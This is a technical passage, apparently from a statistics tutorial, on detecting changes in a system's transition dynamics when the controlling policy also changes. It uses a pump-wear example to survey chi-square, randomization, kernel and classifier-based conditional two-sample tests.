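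They prove that, in a linear model whose noise is uncorrelated with the parents of Y, a causal change point implies a change in the mechanism of Y. The converse does not hold. In the earlier example of a masked change, the kernel changed but the overall wear rate did not, so the empty set is invariant and, by their definition, no causal change point occurred. An analyst who already knows the parents should use them, because a test that accepts any invariant set can miss some mechanism changes.

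Hidden variables can also produce a causal change point without any change in the mechanism. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, and Y always equals X plus H plus noise. When X stops depending on H, the slope of Y on X falls from 5/3 to 1, and no other set of recorded variables is invariant either. The same could happen with the pump if an automatic controller replaced the operator who listens to it.

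### Several invariant sets

In the pump table, both the action alone and the action with the alarm were invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows when this happens. If no regime alters the mechanism of Y, every set that contains all the parents of Y and none of its effects is invariant. These are the only invariant sets if the regimes also differ enough to rule out any set that lacks a parent or includes an effect. The parents are then the smallest invariant set, but not the only one. In simulations with eight candidate variables, the test accepted 92 to 100 percent of the sets made up of the parents and one other variable that was not an effect of Y.

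This matters less for monitoring than for finding causes. Monitoring does not require the exact parents, since any set that contains all of them and no effects of the next state gives a valid hypothesis. In Patel's setting, which has no hidden causes, adding a sensor reading from before the action does not make the hypothesis invalid. The alarm, however, passed in the table only because it worked the same way under both policies. A monitor that conditioned on it would report a changed pump as soon as the technician adjusted the alarm.

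For a search, having several invariant sets means that the intersection may leave out true parents. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the parents are X₁ and X₃, but X₁ and X₂ also form an invariant set, because X₂ drives X₃ in the same way in every regime. Only X₁ belongs to every invariant set. Their method looks for such variables directly, using a score for how far a set C is from invariance:

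I(C) = Σ_{e<f} w_ef [ ‖β_e − β_f‖² + ρ (ν_e − ν_f)² ].

The score compares the regression coefficients, β_e and β_f, and the mean squared errors, ν_e and ν_f, for each pair of regimes e and f, with weights w_ef and ρ. To test a variable, the method finds the lowest score among sets that exclude it. If even that score is too high to be due to chance, the variable belongs to every invariant set and must be a parent. This takes one test per variable instead of one per subset. Mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over yes-or-no choices, finds each lowest score without checking every subset. The thresholds come from a bootstrap, which simulates sampling error from the data. The error guarantee holds only in large samples. In simulations with ten candidate variables and 500 rows per regime, this method found more true parents than the original, and both kept false causes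 within the 5 percent limit.

A monitor with a fixed set does not need this search, but it can use the score to measure the size of a change, which a p-value does not measure. Because the score compares slopes, it also detects the change from 0.2 to 0.8 that the residual test misses. The score still assumes a linear law, so if the true relationship is curved, a new policy that moves the pump to higher loads can raise the score even when the dynamics have not changed.

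### False alarms when the regimes barely overlap

Large differences between regimes help to identify causes, but they can make the tests unreliable. Patel compared several test designs on simulated data with ten candidates, five regimes and a sample size of 2,000. The interventions strongly shifted the variables' means. Each design tested the true parents 150 times for each of three mechanisms: one linear, one that kept rising along a curve and one that levelled off. The mechanism of Y never changed, so every rejection of the true parents was a Type I error. The nominal error rate was 0.05. The last column gives each design's power to reject a set made up of the parents and one effect of Y.

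| Design | Type I error, linear | Type I error, rising | Type I error, levelling off | Power, parents plus an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by predicted value | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.240 | 0.81 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.00 |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.160 | 0.86 |
| Flexible regression, groups by predictors | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.28 |

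The first design fits one regression to the pooled data, groups rows with similar predicted values and compares their residuals across regimes. Two rows can have the same predicted value but very different predictors, such as a cool pump under heavy load and a hot pump under light load. If the regression errs in different ways for the two, and one regime contains mostly cool pumps, the residuals will differ across regimes even if the mechanism is the same, and the test will wrongly detect a change.

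The generalised covariance measure, a general test of conditional independence, regresses both the target and the regime label on the predictors and checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. Here the predictors almost determined the regime, which left the regression for the regime label close to degenerate, and the test almost always rejected the true parents. Reducing the smoothing in the regressions lowered the error rate only to 0.133.

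A large policy change can create the same conditions. If the old policy almost always ran the pump gently and the new one almost always runs it hard, the action nearly identifies the policy. A poorly calibrated test is then most likely to report a changed pump just after a new policy goes live, when the analyst most needs to distinguish a change in the pump from a change in the policy.

Patel chose the last design in the table, which groups rows with similar predictors and shuffles the regime labels only within each group. Its Type I error rate is still slightly too high, and Patel calls the design approximately calibrated. The mechanism of Y stayed fixed throughout the experiment, which therefore does not measure how often this design would detect a real change in that mechanism. But the drop in power from 0.86 to 0.28 suggests that the better calibration comes with a large loss of sensitivity.

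## Tests for finite state and action spaces

When states and actions take only a few values, an analyst can compare transition counts for each state-action pair, which avoids the regression errors that caused false alarms in Patel's experiments. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived the standard chi-square tests for Markov chains without actions. Anderson (1976), in *Panels and Time Series Analysis*, describes an example of the data they had in mind, in which interviewers asked voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to October 1940 which party they intended to vote for. One of the 1957 tests checks whether several groups of people follow the same chain. To compare regimes, the analyst replaces the group with the regime and the state with the state-action pair.

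### The chi-square test within each pair

Let N_e(s, a) be the number of visits to a pair in regime e. Let P̂_e(s' | s, a) be the share of those visits that led to s', and P̂(s' | s, a) the same share in the pooled data. The statistic for the pair is

X²(s, a) = Σ_e Σ_{s'} N_e(s, a) × [P̂_e(s' | s, a) − P̂(s' | s, a)]² / P̂(s' | s, a).

If the kernel is the same in every regime and the counts are large, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (k − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom, where k is the number of regimes and m the number of possible next states. With two regimes and two next states, there is one degree of freedom, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level when X² exceeds 3.84.

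The table applies the test to the earlier false alarm, with 1,000 visits to "ok" in each regime.

| Steps from "ok" | Worn, old policy | Worn, new policy | Pooled rate | X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 40 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hard | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both actions together | 80 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 | 0.125 | 37.0 |

In the bottom row, the pooled rate predicts 125 worn pumps in each regime, and both counts miss this by 45. The worn pumps contribute 2 × 45²/125 = 32.4 to the statistic and the others 2 × 45²/875 = 4.6. The total of 37.0 is far above 3.84, but it reflects only the change of policy. Within each action the rates agree exactly, so the statistic is 0. (Real counts would scatter, and each X² would average about 1 under the null hypothesis.)

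The earlier masked change gives the opposite result. X² is 0 when the actions are pooled, but when they are tested separately it is 14.1 for gentle running and 2.4 for hard running.

The analyst can test the whole kernel by adding up the statistics and their degrees of freedom, because the statistics for different pairs are independent in large samples. In the masked change, the sum is 16.6 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0003. The full pump has four pairs, including the two that start from "worn", so its test has four degrees of freedom. A pair that occurs in only one regime adds nothing to either sum, and neither does a next state that never follows a given pair.

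Adding the statistics works well when many pairs have changed a little, but it can miss a large change in one pair. Suppose a machine has 100 pairs with one degree of freedom each, and the only pair that has changed has a statistic of 14.1. The other 99 statistics add up to about 99 on average, so the total is near 113, below the 124.3 required to reject. The analyst could instead test each pair at level 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm within 5 percent. The changed pair has a p-value of 0.00017, so this procedure rejects and identifies the pair.

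The same formula handles more than two regimes. If the old and new policies each ran for six months, the analyst can label the rows by month and compare twelve regimes, with eleven degrees of freedom for each of the pump's state-action pairs. This comparison would detect a December effect that a comparison of whole years misses, though each month has fewer visits to each pair.

### When the chi-square approximation holds

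Anderson and Goodman mainly considered many individuals, each observed a few times. A controller's log is usually one long sequence, and *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains* (Billingsley, 1961) surveys that case. Neither setting includes a policy, which may base today's action on something that happened last month.

Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, extend the theory to policies that change over time and depend on the whole history. They scale the error in each estimated transition probability by the square root of the number of visits to its state-action pair. In a long log, the scaled errors behave like those from independent draws, and errors for different pairs are independent. Their limiting distribution depends only on the kernel, so the policy affects the precision of an estimate only through the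 number of visits. They use this result to derive a chi-square test of a log against a fixed table, such as an engineer's 0.05 and 0.20. Comparing two regimes uses the same approximation for each regime's counts.

The theorem requires that the influence of any one step on the later log fade and that the policy keep returning to every pair. The expected wait between visits to a pair may grow, but it must grow more slowly than the number of visits so far. Su and colleagues also prove that the approximation can fail when a policy abandons an action too quickly. For example, if a controller runs an "ok" pump hard with probability 1/t² at step t, the probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of hard steps stays below two however long the log becomes. For policies like this, they show that there are kernels for which no estimator becomes steadily more precise as the log grows.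 Their analysis doesn't settle what happens for policies between these two cases.

### Why ordinary permutation tests fail

When counts are small, an analyst would normally use a permutation test, which needs no large-sample approximation. She shuffles the data many times, recomputing the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of orderings, including the original, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The test is valid if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely under the null hypothesis.

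The rows of a log aren't exchangeable. Each row must start in the state where the previous one ended, which rules out most shuffles. When a controller learns from results, even the orders that meet this constraint have different probabilities.

For example, suppose a naive learning controller runs an "ok" pump gently until a gentle step first ends in "worn", and runs it hard from then on. The results of its gentle steps are always a series of "ok" followed by a single "worn". An analyst who suspects that gentle running has become riskier shuffles these n results and checks how late the "worn" comes. It comes last in only one shuffle in n, so her p-value is 1/n, and at the 5 percent level she rejects whenever there are 20 or more gentle steps. With a constant wear rate of 0.05, the controller reaches 20 gentle steps with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. The test's false alarm rate is therefore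 about 38 percent instead of 5 percent, because the controller stops collecting gentle-step data after the first bad result.

### An exact test by reordering the log

Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, correct for this by using the policy's known probabilities. The probability of a log is

p(s₁) × Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t, history) × Π_t P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

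where π_t is the policy at step t. Consider only reorderings that begin in the same state as the original and in which each next state equals the following row's current state. If the kernel never changed, the last product is the same for all of them, because they contain the same transitions. The analyst doesn't know its value, but it cancels when she compares orderings. Only the policy's product differs, and she can calculate it.

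Take a log with four rows:

1. "ok", gentle, then "ok"
2. "ok", hard, then "ok"
3. "ok", hard, then "worn"
4. "worn", gentle, then "ok"

Row 4 must come directly after row 3, since no other row ends in "worn", so 6 of the 24 orders are permissible. Suppose the controller runs an "ok" pump hard with probability 0.5 until hard running first causes wear, and with probability 0.1 afterwards. It always runs a worn pump gently. Each order's weight is the probability of its sequence of actions, divided by the total for all six orders, 0.59.

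| Order of rows | Probability of the actions | Weight | Later hard step ends in wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (observed) | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.212 | Yes |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.212 | Yes |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.381 | Yes |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.042 | No |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.076 | No |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.076 | No |

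In the observed order, the first hard step leaves the pump "ok" and the second wears it out, which might suggest that hard running has become riskier. The p-value is the total weight of the orders that share this feature, about 0.81. Counting the six orders equally would give 0.5. The weighted value is higher because the controller avoids hard running after wear, so a worn result is likely to come last even if the risk has not changed. The naive controller above never runs the pump gently again after wear, but any order that puts the wear earlier would require it to. Those orders therefore have weight 0, and the p-value is 1. This removes the false alarm, but the test can no longer detect a change from the gentle steps.

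A longer log has too many permissible orders to list, so Nair and Janson draw a random sample of them. If the draws are not uniform, the weights must also correct for each order's probability of being drawn. The Type I error rate stays at or below the chosen level for any log length and any number of draws, although more draws usually increase the power. The analyst may use any statistic, including the summed X² from the previous test. A policy switch needs no special treatment because each action's probability comes from the policy running at that step.

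Nair and Janson simulated a Markov decision process with three states in a circle. Two actions moved the system one place forward or back. Each worked as intended with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved the system the other way. Under the alternative hypothesis, the two actions swapped effects at the last step only. Each log had between 10 and 100 steps, with actions chosen by either a partly random or a deterministic version of Q-learning. The test drew 100 reorderings of each log. To compute its statistic, it fitted a simple classifier to the whole log and measured the classifier's error on the last transition.

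Over 1,000 trials per setting, the false alarm rate matched the intended 5 percent. For the partly random algorithm, drawing each next row uniformly from the permissible ones gave the highest power. With the deterministic algorithm, this method did about as well as one that imitated the policy's choices, and both came close to the power of a test on independent transitions. Power is limited here because the change affects only one transition. Even someone who knew the original kernel could do no better than reject when the last step went in the unlikely direction, which happens 5 percent of the time without a change and 95 percent with one. The simulation shows that the test can detect one odd transition in a short log, but it doesn't measure how well the test detects a small, lasting change in a wear rate.

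The method needs the probability of every action at every step. Engineers can compute these for a controller if they have kept its software and anything it had learned by that step, but not for a human operator who sometimes overrides it. The theory also assumes discrete data. A finely measured temperature rarely takes the same value twice, even though a computer stores it as a discrete number. If no state recurs, the original order is the only permissible one and the p-value is always 1. Nair and Janson warn that even with discrete states there are usually very few permissible reorderings unless the state space is fairly small.

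Unequal weights weaken the test further. Nair and Janson measure this with an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 4.0 for the six orders in the table. A large policy change makes the weights more uneven. If the old policy seldom ran the pump hard and the new one usually does, orders that move many steps with the pump running hard into the old period have almost no weight.

### How long a log has to be

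Computer scientists study how long a log must be under the name *identity testing*. The tester knows a reference chain exactly, sees one long sequence from an unknown chain, and must decide correctly, with high probability, whether the unknown chain is the reference or differs from it by more than ε. For independent draws from a distribution over d values, the required number of draws is proportional to √d/ε². *Identity testing of reversible Markov chains* (2021) describes the problem for Markov chains as "far from being settled", but useful bounds already exist.

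Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, measure the difference between two chains by the state where their next-state distributions differ most. Up to logarithmic factors, their test needs a sequence of length

(1/π_min) × max(√d/ε², t_mix).

Here d is the number of states, and π_min is the share of time the reference chain spends in its rarest state. The mixing time t_mix is roughly the number of steps before the starting state has little effect on the chain's distribution. The test first checks that the sequence visits each state about as often as the reference chain would. Then, for each state, it applies a test designed for independent draws to the states that immediately follow that state, and accepts the reference only if every state passes.

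The factor 1/π_min arises because the test needs enough visits to every state, including the rarest. If the chain visits a state once every thousand steps on average, collecting 200 visits takes about 200,000 steps. Wolfer and Kontorovich also construct chains for which every test needs a sequence of length about √d/(ε² π_min), so no test can avoid this dependence in general. They give a sharper bound for chains in which each state has few possible successors, where the factor √d matters less. Testing takes less data than estimating the whole kernel, for which d replaces √d.

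Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the pump's state-action pairs form a Markov chain, so the rarest pair, rather than the rarest state, determines how long the log must be. Suppose again that a crew returns a worn pump to "ok" by the next step half the time. If the policy runs an "ok" pump hard one time in ten, that pair makes up about 8.9 percent of all steps, and collecting 200 visits to it takes about 2,300 steps. If the policy runs an "ok" pump hard one time in a thousand, collecting 200 visits takes about 220,000 steps, and a log of 100,000 steps contains only about 90. Logs this long are needed to detect a change in any pair, however rare. A change in a common pair can be detected much sooner. Unequal visits between regimes reduce power further.

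The check on visit frequencies can't be used unchanged to compare policies. A tester who takes the expected frequencies from the old log would reject the hypothesis of fixed dynamics even if only the policy had changed. She has to calculate them from the reference kernel and the new policy, or drop the check and test only the next states. An old log also isn't an exact reference, because estimates from it contain errors.

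In *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (2017), Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin had earlier studied chains in which moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. If such a chain can reach every state, it spends equal time in each, so no state is rare. For n states, they found that the required trajectory length is about n/ε, plus a term that depends on how long the reference chain takes to reach its states. Their ε measures distance differently and is zero when the two chains share a set of states that the system cannot leave and behave identically within it.

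They illustrate this with two chains on seven states. In both, states 5, 6 and 7 form a triangle that the chain cannot leave, and the chains differ only in how they move among states 1 to 4. A sequence that starts in the triangle stays there, so it cannot be used to tell the chains apart, however long it is. Similarly, if a policy never runs the pump hard, its data cannot be used to test whether the dynamics of hard running have changed.

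## Tests for continuous states and actions

Counting transitions works only when the same state-action pair occurs many times. Suppose the pump's log instead records the bearing temperature S, the running speed A and the temperature one minute later, S', each to several decimal places. Then no pair occurs twice, so an analyst comparing the regimes at one pair has to use rows from nearby pairs.

The simplest approach is to sort the state-action pairs into bins and test within each bin, but a policy change can then cause a false alarm. Suppose the next temperature averages 40 degrees plus 0.02 degrees for every revolution per minute (rpm). In a bin from 1,000 to 1,200 rpm, an old policy that averages 1,050 rpm gives a mean of 61 degrees, and a new policy that averages 1,150 rpm gives 63. With enough rows, a test within this bin will reject the hypothesis that the dynamics stayed fixed, even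 though the pump has not changed. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer rows.

### No test is valid for every fixed law

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this difficulty has no general solution. If a test of whether X is independent of Y given a continuous variable Z has a Type I error rate of at most α for every continuous distribution in which that independence holds, its power is at most α against every alternative, at every sample size. At the 5 percent level, such a test is no more powerful than rejecting at random 5 percent of the time. The theorem holds even if all the variables are bounded. X and Y may be discrete, so the theorem covers the comparison of two transition kernels, with Y as the regime label. It does not extend to unconditional independence, for which shuffling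 the data gives a valid test with real power.

The proof takes a system that has changed and constructs an unchanged one that produces nearly the same data. Suppose that after a changeover the pump runs 2 degrees hotter at every temperature and speed. A second pump follows a fixed law that depends on the thirtieth decimal place of the speed. It matches the first pump's original behavior when that digit is even and runs 2 degrees hotter when it is odd. If the digit happens to be even in every row before the changeover and odd in every row after it, the two pumps' logs are practically identical. But the second pump satisfies the null hypothesis, because its exact speed determines the regime. A test that usually rejects for the first pump will usually reject for the second, which is a Type I error. Shah and Peters do this in binary, appending the digits of X to those of Z and adding a little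 noise to keep the distribution continuous. The thirtieth decimal place comes from a similar example in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025).

The theorem does not apply when Z takes only a few values, so it does not affect the tests based on counts. It also does not apply to a test that only needs to be valid for a narrower class of laws. For example, an analyst can reasonably assume that temperature varies smoothly with a pump's speed, which rules out laws in which temperature depends on the thirtieth decimal place of the speed. Her error rate then depends on that assumption.

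Another escape is to know the distribution of the regime label given the state and action. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether the old controller π₀ or the new controller π₁ acts, and both use only the current state. The probability that the new controller acted, given the pair, is then

π₁(a | s) / [π₀(a | s) + π₁(a | s)].

When controllers are chosen at random, an analyst who knows both policies can redraw all the controller labels many times from their known probabilities and check whether the real labels give an unusually large statistic. This requires no smoothness assumption about the pump, but it tests only whether the dynamics depend on which controller is acting. It cannot be used when engineers switch controllers once, on a single date, because the controller is then not chosen at random.

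### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters propose a test that reduces the problem to two regressions. Let E be 1 for rows from the new regime and 0 for rows from the old one. The analyst estimates e(s, a), the probability that a row with this pair comes from the new regime, and g(s, a), the mean next state in the pooled data. For each row, she multiplies the two prediction errors:

R_i = [E_i − ê(S_i, A_i)] × [S'_i − ĝ(S_i, A_i)].

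The generalised covariance measure, one of the designs that Patel compared, is the average of these products, scaled by its standard error:

T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R).

If the kernel is fixed, a row's regime does not help predict whether the pump ends up hotter than expected for its pair. T then approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level when |T| exceeds 1.96.

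This requires the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. For example, each could shrink faster than 1/√n, a rate many flexible regressions can achieve. The condition involves a product because the errors bias T only where both regressions are wrong, so an accurate regression can compensate for a poor one.

For a fixed pair, the covariance between a yes-or-no label and the next state is e(1 − e) times the difference between the two regimes' means. The quantity behind T is therefore

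ρ = mean of e(S, A) × [1 − e(S, A)] × [g₁(S, A) − g₀(S, A)],

where g₁ and g₀ are the mean next states in the new and old regimes. The test has power only if ρ differs from zero, and some real changes leave it at zero. Suppose a new lubricant increases the standard deviation of the next temperature from 1 to 3 degrees at every pair without moving the mean. Then g₁ equals g₀ everywhere, and the test cannot detect the change with any amount of data. Or suppose the lubricant makes the pump 2 degrees hotter at low speeds and 2 degrees cooler at high speeds. If both regimes use both speeds equally often, the differences cancel.

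An analyst who suspects such changes can test for them. Adding the squared temperature as a second outcome reveals the change in variance, because the mean of the squared temperature rises by 9 − 1 = 8 at every pair. Shah and Peters allow many outcomes at once and base the test on the largest |T|, provided the analyst did not choose the outcomes using the same data. Multiplying R by +1 at low speeds and −1 at high speeds keeps the two mean changes from cancelling. A weighted version of the test estimates such signs from part of the data.

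The *density ratio* d₁(s, a)/d₀(s, a) is how many times as often a pair occurs under the new regime as under the old. With equal numbers of rows, a ratio of 99 means that e is 0.99 and e(1 − e) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 where the regimes visit a pair equally often. A change confined to pairs that only the new policy favours therefore adds little to T. When most pairs have such lopsided ratios, the regression leaves little of E unexplained, and errors in ê can dominate. This happened in Patel's experiment. In their own simulations, however, Shah and Peters found the test competitive with established alternatives.

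The theory also assumes independent rows from one distribution, whereas a controller's log is a single series whose state-action distribution changes. In 2025, Wieck-Sosa and colleagues introduced a *dynamic generalised covariance measure* for a single non-stationary series. Its regressions can vary over time, and it estimates locally how the products of the errors vary and how they are correlated from step to step. This suits a log in which two controllers alternate while the pump slowly ages, since the regressions can follow the ageing. It is less suited to a single changeover, because a regression that varies with time can predict the regime from the date alone, leaving no error to correlate with the temperature.

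### Average differences between conditional distributions

Other tests compare whole distributions using a similarity function, which statisticians also call a kernel, though it has nothing to do with the transition kernel. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp[−(x − y)²/(2ℓ²)], where the *lengthscale* ℓ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. The squared *maximum mean discrepancy* between distributions P and Q is

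MMD²(P, Q) = mean k(X, X̃) + mean k(Y, Ỹ) − 2 × mean k(X, Y),

where X and X̃ are independent draws from P, and Y and Ỹ from Q. With this similarity function, it is zero only if the distributions are the same. For the lubricant that triples the standard deviation, assuming normal noise and a lengthscale of 1 degree, it is 0.58 + 0.23 − 0.60, or about 0.20, although the means are equal.

Chattejee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, average the squared discrepancy between the two conditional distributions over the conditioning variable, here the state-action pair. Their test needs a next state from both laws at every recorded pair. Two ordinary logs do not provide this, but a log and a simulator do. An analyst can take each recorded pair, have a world model generate a next state for it, and compare the generated state y with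 the real one, x. For neighbouring rows u and v, she computes

H(u, v) = k(x_u, x_v) + k(y_u, y_v) − k(x_u, y_v) − k(y_u, x_v),

and averages H over each row and its nearest neighbours. If the simulator is right, H averages zero even when the neighbouring rows have different speeds, because the real and simulated states follow the same law within each row. The test therefore avoids the false alarm from bins. In large samples, the scaled average is approximately normal, with a variance that the analyst can estimate directly.

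An analyst who can simulate repeatedly can also get an exact p-value. She generates extra sets of next states, compares each with a simulated reference set, and counts how many differ from it at least as much as the real data do. This does not conflict with the impossibility theorem, because the simulator specifies one of the two laws completely. The guarantee assumes independent rows. In a single log, each next state is also the following row's current state, so rows from separate runs are safer.

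When two policies have visited different pairs, the analyst has to estimate each law by regression and decide how much each pair should count. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, show that several published measures differ mainly in this weighting. For a system with finitely many pairs, and a similarity function on pairs that counts only exact matches, their family reduces to

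Σ_{s,a} p(s, a)^r × MMD²(P₁(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a)),

where p(s, a) is the pair's share of a mixture of the two regimes. The measure of Chattejee and colleagues has r = 1. Suppose only hard running has changed. If its share rises from 10 to 60 percent, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.6 with r = 1 and from 0.01 to 0.36 with r = 2. With r = 0 the weight is always 1, so the measure does not depend on the policy, but rare pairs then count fully even though the data determine them poorly.

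Moskvichev and colleagues also propose an estimator that combines a model of the next state with an estimate of e(s, a), so that only the product of the two errors matters, as in the generalised covariance measure. The estimator divides by the estimated probability that a row comes from a given regime, so at a pair where the old regime contributes 1 percent of the rows, each old row's prediction error is multiplied by 100. Their proof assumes that these probabilities stay above a fixed positive value, which is false when the density ratio is unbounded.

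### Locating the change with confidence bounds

A single average does not show where the dynamics differ. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, compare the regimes separately at every input. The analyst fits one regression to each regime and computes error bounds B₀(s, a) and B₁(s, a). With probability at least 1 − δ₀ and 1 − δ₁ respectively, the true mean stays within these bounds at all pairs at once. She rejects at a pair when

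|ĝ₁(s, a) − ĝ₀(s, a)| > B₀(s, a) + B₁(s, a).

If the true means at a pair are equal and both bounds hold, the estimates cannot differ by more than this. The probability of any false rejection is therefore at most δ₀ + δ₁, with no further correction for testing many pairs.

If the bounds at 1,100 rpm are 0.5 and 0.6 degrees, a difference of 1.5 degrees is enough to reject. At 1,800 rpm, where the old policy seldom ran the pump, the old policy's bound might be 4 degrees, and a difference of 3 degrees would not be enough. A large density ratio therefore reduces the test's power at the affected state-action pairs but does not cause false alarms.

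The bounds come from *kernel ridge regression*, which fits a smooth function by penalising sharp variation. Each bound is B(s, a) = β × σ(s, a), where σ is large far from the data. To compute β, the analyst must supply a limit on how sharply the true mean can vary and another on the noise. The impossibility theorem does not apply because of these assumed limits. One version of the guarantee allows each state-action pair to depend on earlier results, as in a real controller's log. It also holds at all sample sizes at once, which matters for monitoring during operation.

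In practice the limits are hard to know, and the theoretical bounds are very conservative. In simulations by Massiani and colleagues, the test's errors barely changed with the chosen error rate, so they also set β by a bootstrap, which compares pairs of data sets resampled from the same regime. The bootstrapped test had much more power, but it has no proven guarantee and raised too many false alarms on small data sets.

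The basic test compares only means. Replacing the next state with its similarities to all possible states lets the test compare whole distributions. With a Gaussian similarity function, this version detected differences in the shape of the noise that the basic test missed, but it was less sensitive when only the means differed.

Massiani and colleagues also simulated a system that rotates its state at each step and adds noise. They compared 2,000 reference transitions with the latest 50 and changed the rotation after 200 steps. The test detected the change before all 50 transitions came from the new dynamics. In higher dimensions, detection required a larger change. They suggest that the new rotation took the system to states with little reference data, so the bounds widened when the dynamics changed.

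### Subtracting one classifier from another

A classifier that learns to tell old rows from new ones can also be used to estimate how the kernel has changed. Let c(s, a, s') be the probability that a row comes from the new regime given all three entries, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of new and old rows. By Bayes' rule, the odds are the ratio of the sample sizes times the ratio of the row's probabilities. Each row's probability is d(s, a) × P(s' | s, a), so

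log[c/(1 − c)] = log(n₁/n₀) + log[d₁(s, a)/d₀(s, a)] + log[P₁(s' | s, a)/P₀(s' | s, a)].

A second classifier sees only the state and action, and its output is e(s, a):

log[e/(1 − e)] = log(n₁/n₀) + log[d₁(s, a)/d₀(s, a)].

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves the log ratio of the two kernels. In the earlier masked change, a gentle step is four times as likely to come from the new regime as from the old one, and a gentle step that ends in "worn" is twelve times as likely. The difference is log 12 − log 4 = log 3, which matches the tripling of wear from 0.05 to 0.15. In the false alarm, both odds are 1 to 4, so the difference is zero. The log ratio averaged over the new rows equals the kernel term in the Kullback–Leibler split of Budhathoki and colleagues.

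Classifiers make errors, so the subtraction gives the true log ratio plus the difference between the classifiers' errors in log-odds. An output of 0.505 instead of 0.5, where the density ratio is near 1, changes the estimated kernel ratio by only 2 percent, but an output of 0.995 instead of 0.99 doubles the estimate.

Hu and Lei built a test on these ratios in 2024. They weight one regime's rows by the estimated density ratio so that its state-action pairs match the other regime's, then compare how rows from the two regimes rank on the estimated kernel ratio. The weights cause another problem where the policies differ, because a few rows can get much of the total weight. If one of 100 rows has weight 99 and the rest have weight 1, the effective sample size is only about four by the measure Nair and Janson use.

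### Generating next states at the other regime's pairs

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, avoid density ratios by training a generative model of the next state for each regime. The new regime's model generates next states at the old regime's pairs, and the old model does the same at the new pairs. If the kernel is fixed and the models are accurate, the generated states follow the same law as the real ones at the same pairs. For independent samples, the statistic can take the form

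U = max over f and g of | (1/n) Σ_i [f(z₀ᵢ, s'₀ᵢ) − f(z₀ᵢ, ŝ'₀ᵢ)] × [g(z₁ᵢ, s'₁ᵢ) − g(z₁ᵢ, ŝ'₁ᵢ)] |.

Here z₀ᵢ and z₁ᵢ are state-action pairs from the old and new regimes, s' is the real next state, and ŝ' is the generated one. The functions f and g range over a large class of smooth functions. To prevent overfitting, the analyst trains the models on one part of the data and computes the statistic on another. The analyst then uses a bootstrap to set the threshold.

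When the null hypothesis is true, the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. The test has the right error rate in large samples if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), or if one shrinks fast enough to offset slower shrinkage in the other. But each model must be accurate at the state-action pairs that the other regime visits. For example, a model trained on gentle running has to predict hard running if the new policy favours it. A large density ratio therefore makes these error rates hard to achieve, even though the method never computes the ratio.

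Gao and colleagues compared their test with several versions of Hu and Lei's. In one simulation, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Each sample had 1,000 rows, and the nominal error rate was 5 percent. The table gives percentages over 500 repetitions for Hu and Lei's test with a flexible classifier and for the new test with two generative models, a mixture density network and a diffusion model. Power is the detection rate with each threshold adjusted to give a 5 percent false alarm rate.

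| Conditioning variables | Classifier: false alarms | Classifier: power | Mixture network: false alarms | Mixture network: power | Diffusion model: false alarms | Diffusion model: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, same distribution | 4.8 | 69.6 | 3.2 | 20.2 | 3.8 | 27.4 |
| 5, shifted | 2.2 | 99.8 | 4.2 | 30.2 | 4.4 | 60.4 |
| 100, shifted | 39.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 31.4 | 5.0 | 49.2 |

A version with a linear classifier did even worse in the last setting, with a false alarm rate of 53.2 percent. In both shifted settings, the mean of each conditioning variable moved by only 0.4 standard deviations, but these small shifts add up across variables. The density ratio at a typical point in the second sample is about 1.5 with 5 variables and about 3,000 with 100. Tests on a machine with many sensors could therefore give frequent false alarms after a policy change that shifts each sensor's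 readings only modestly.

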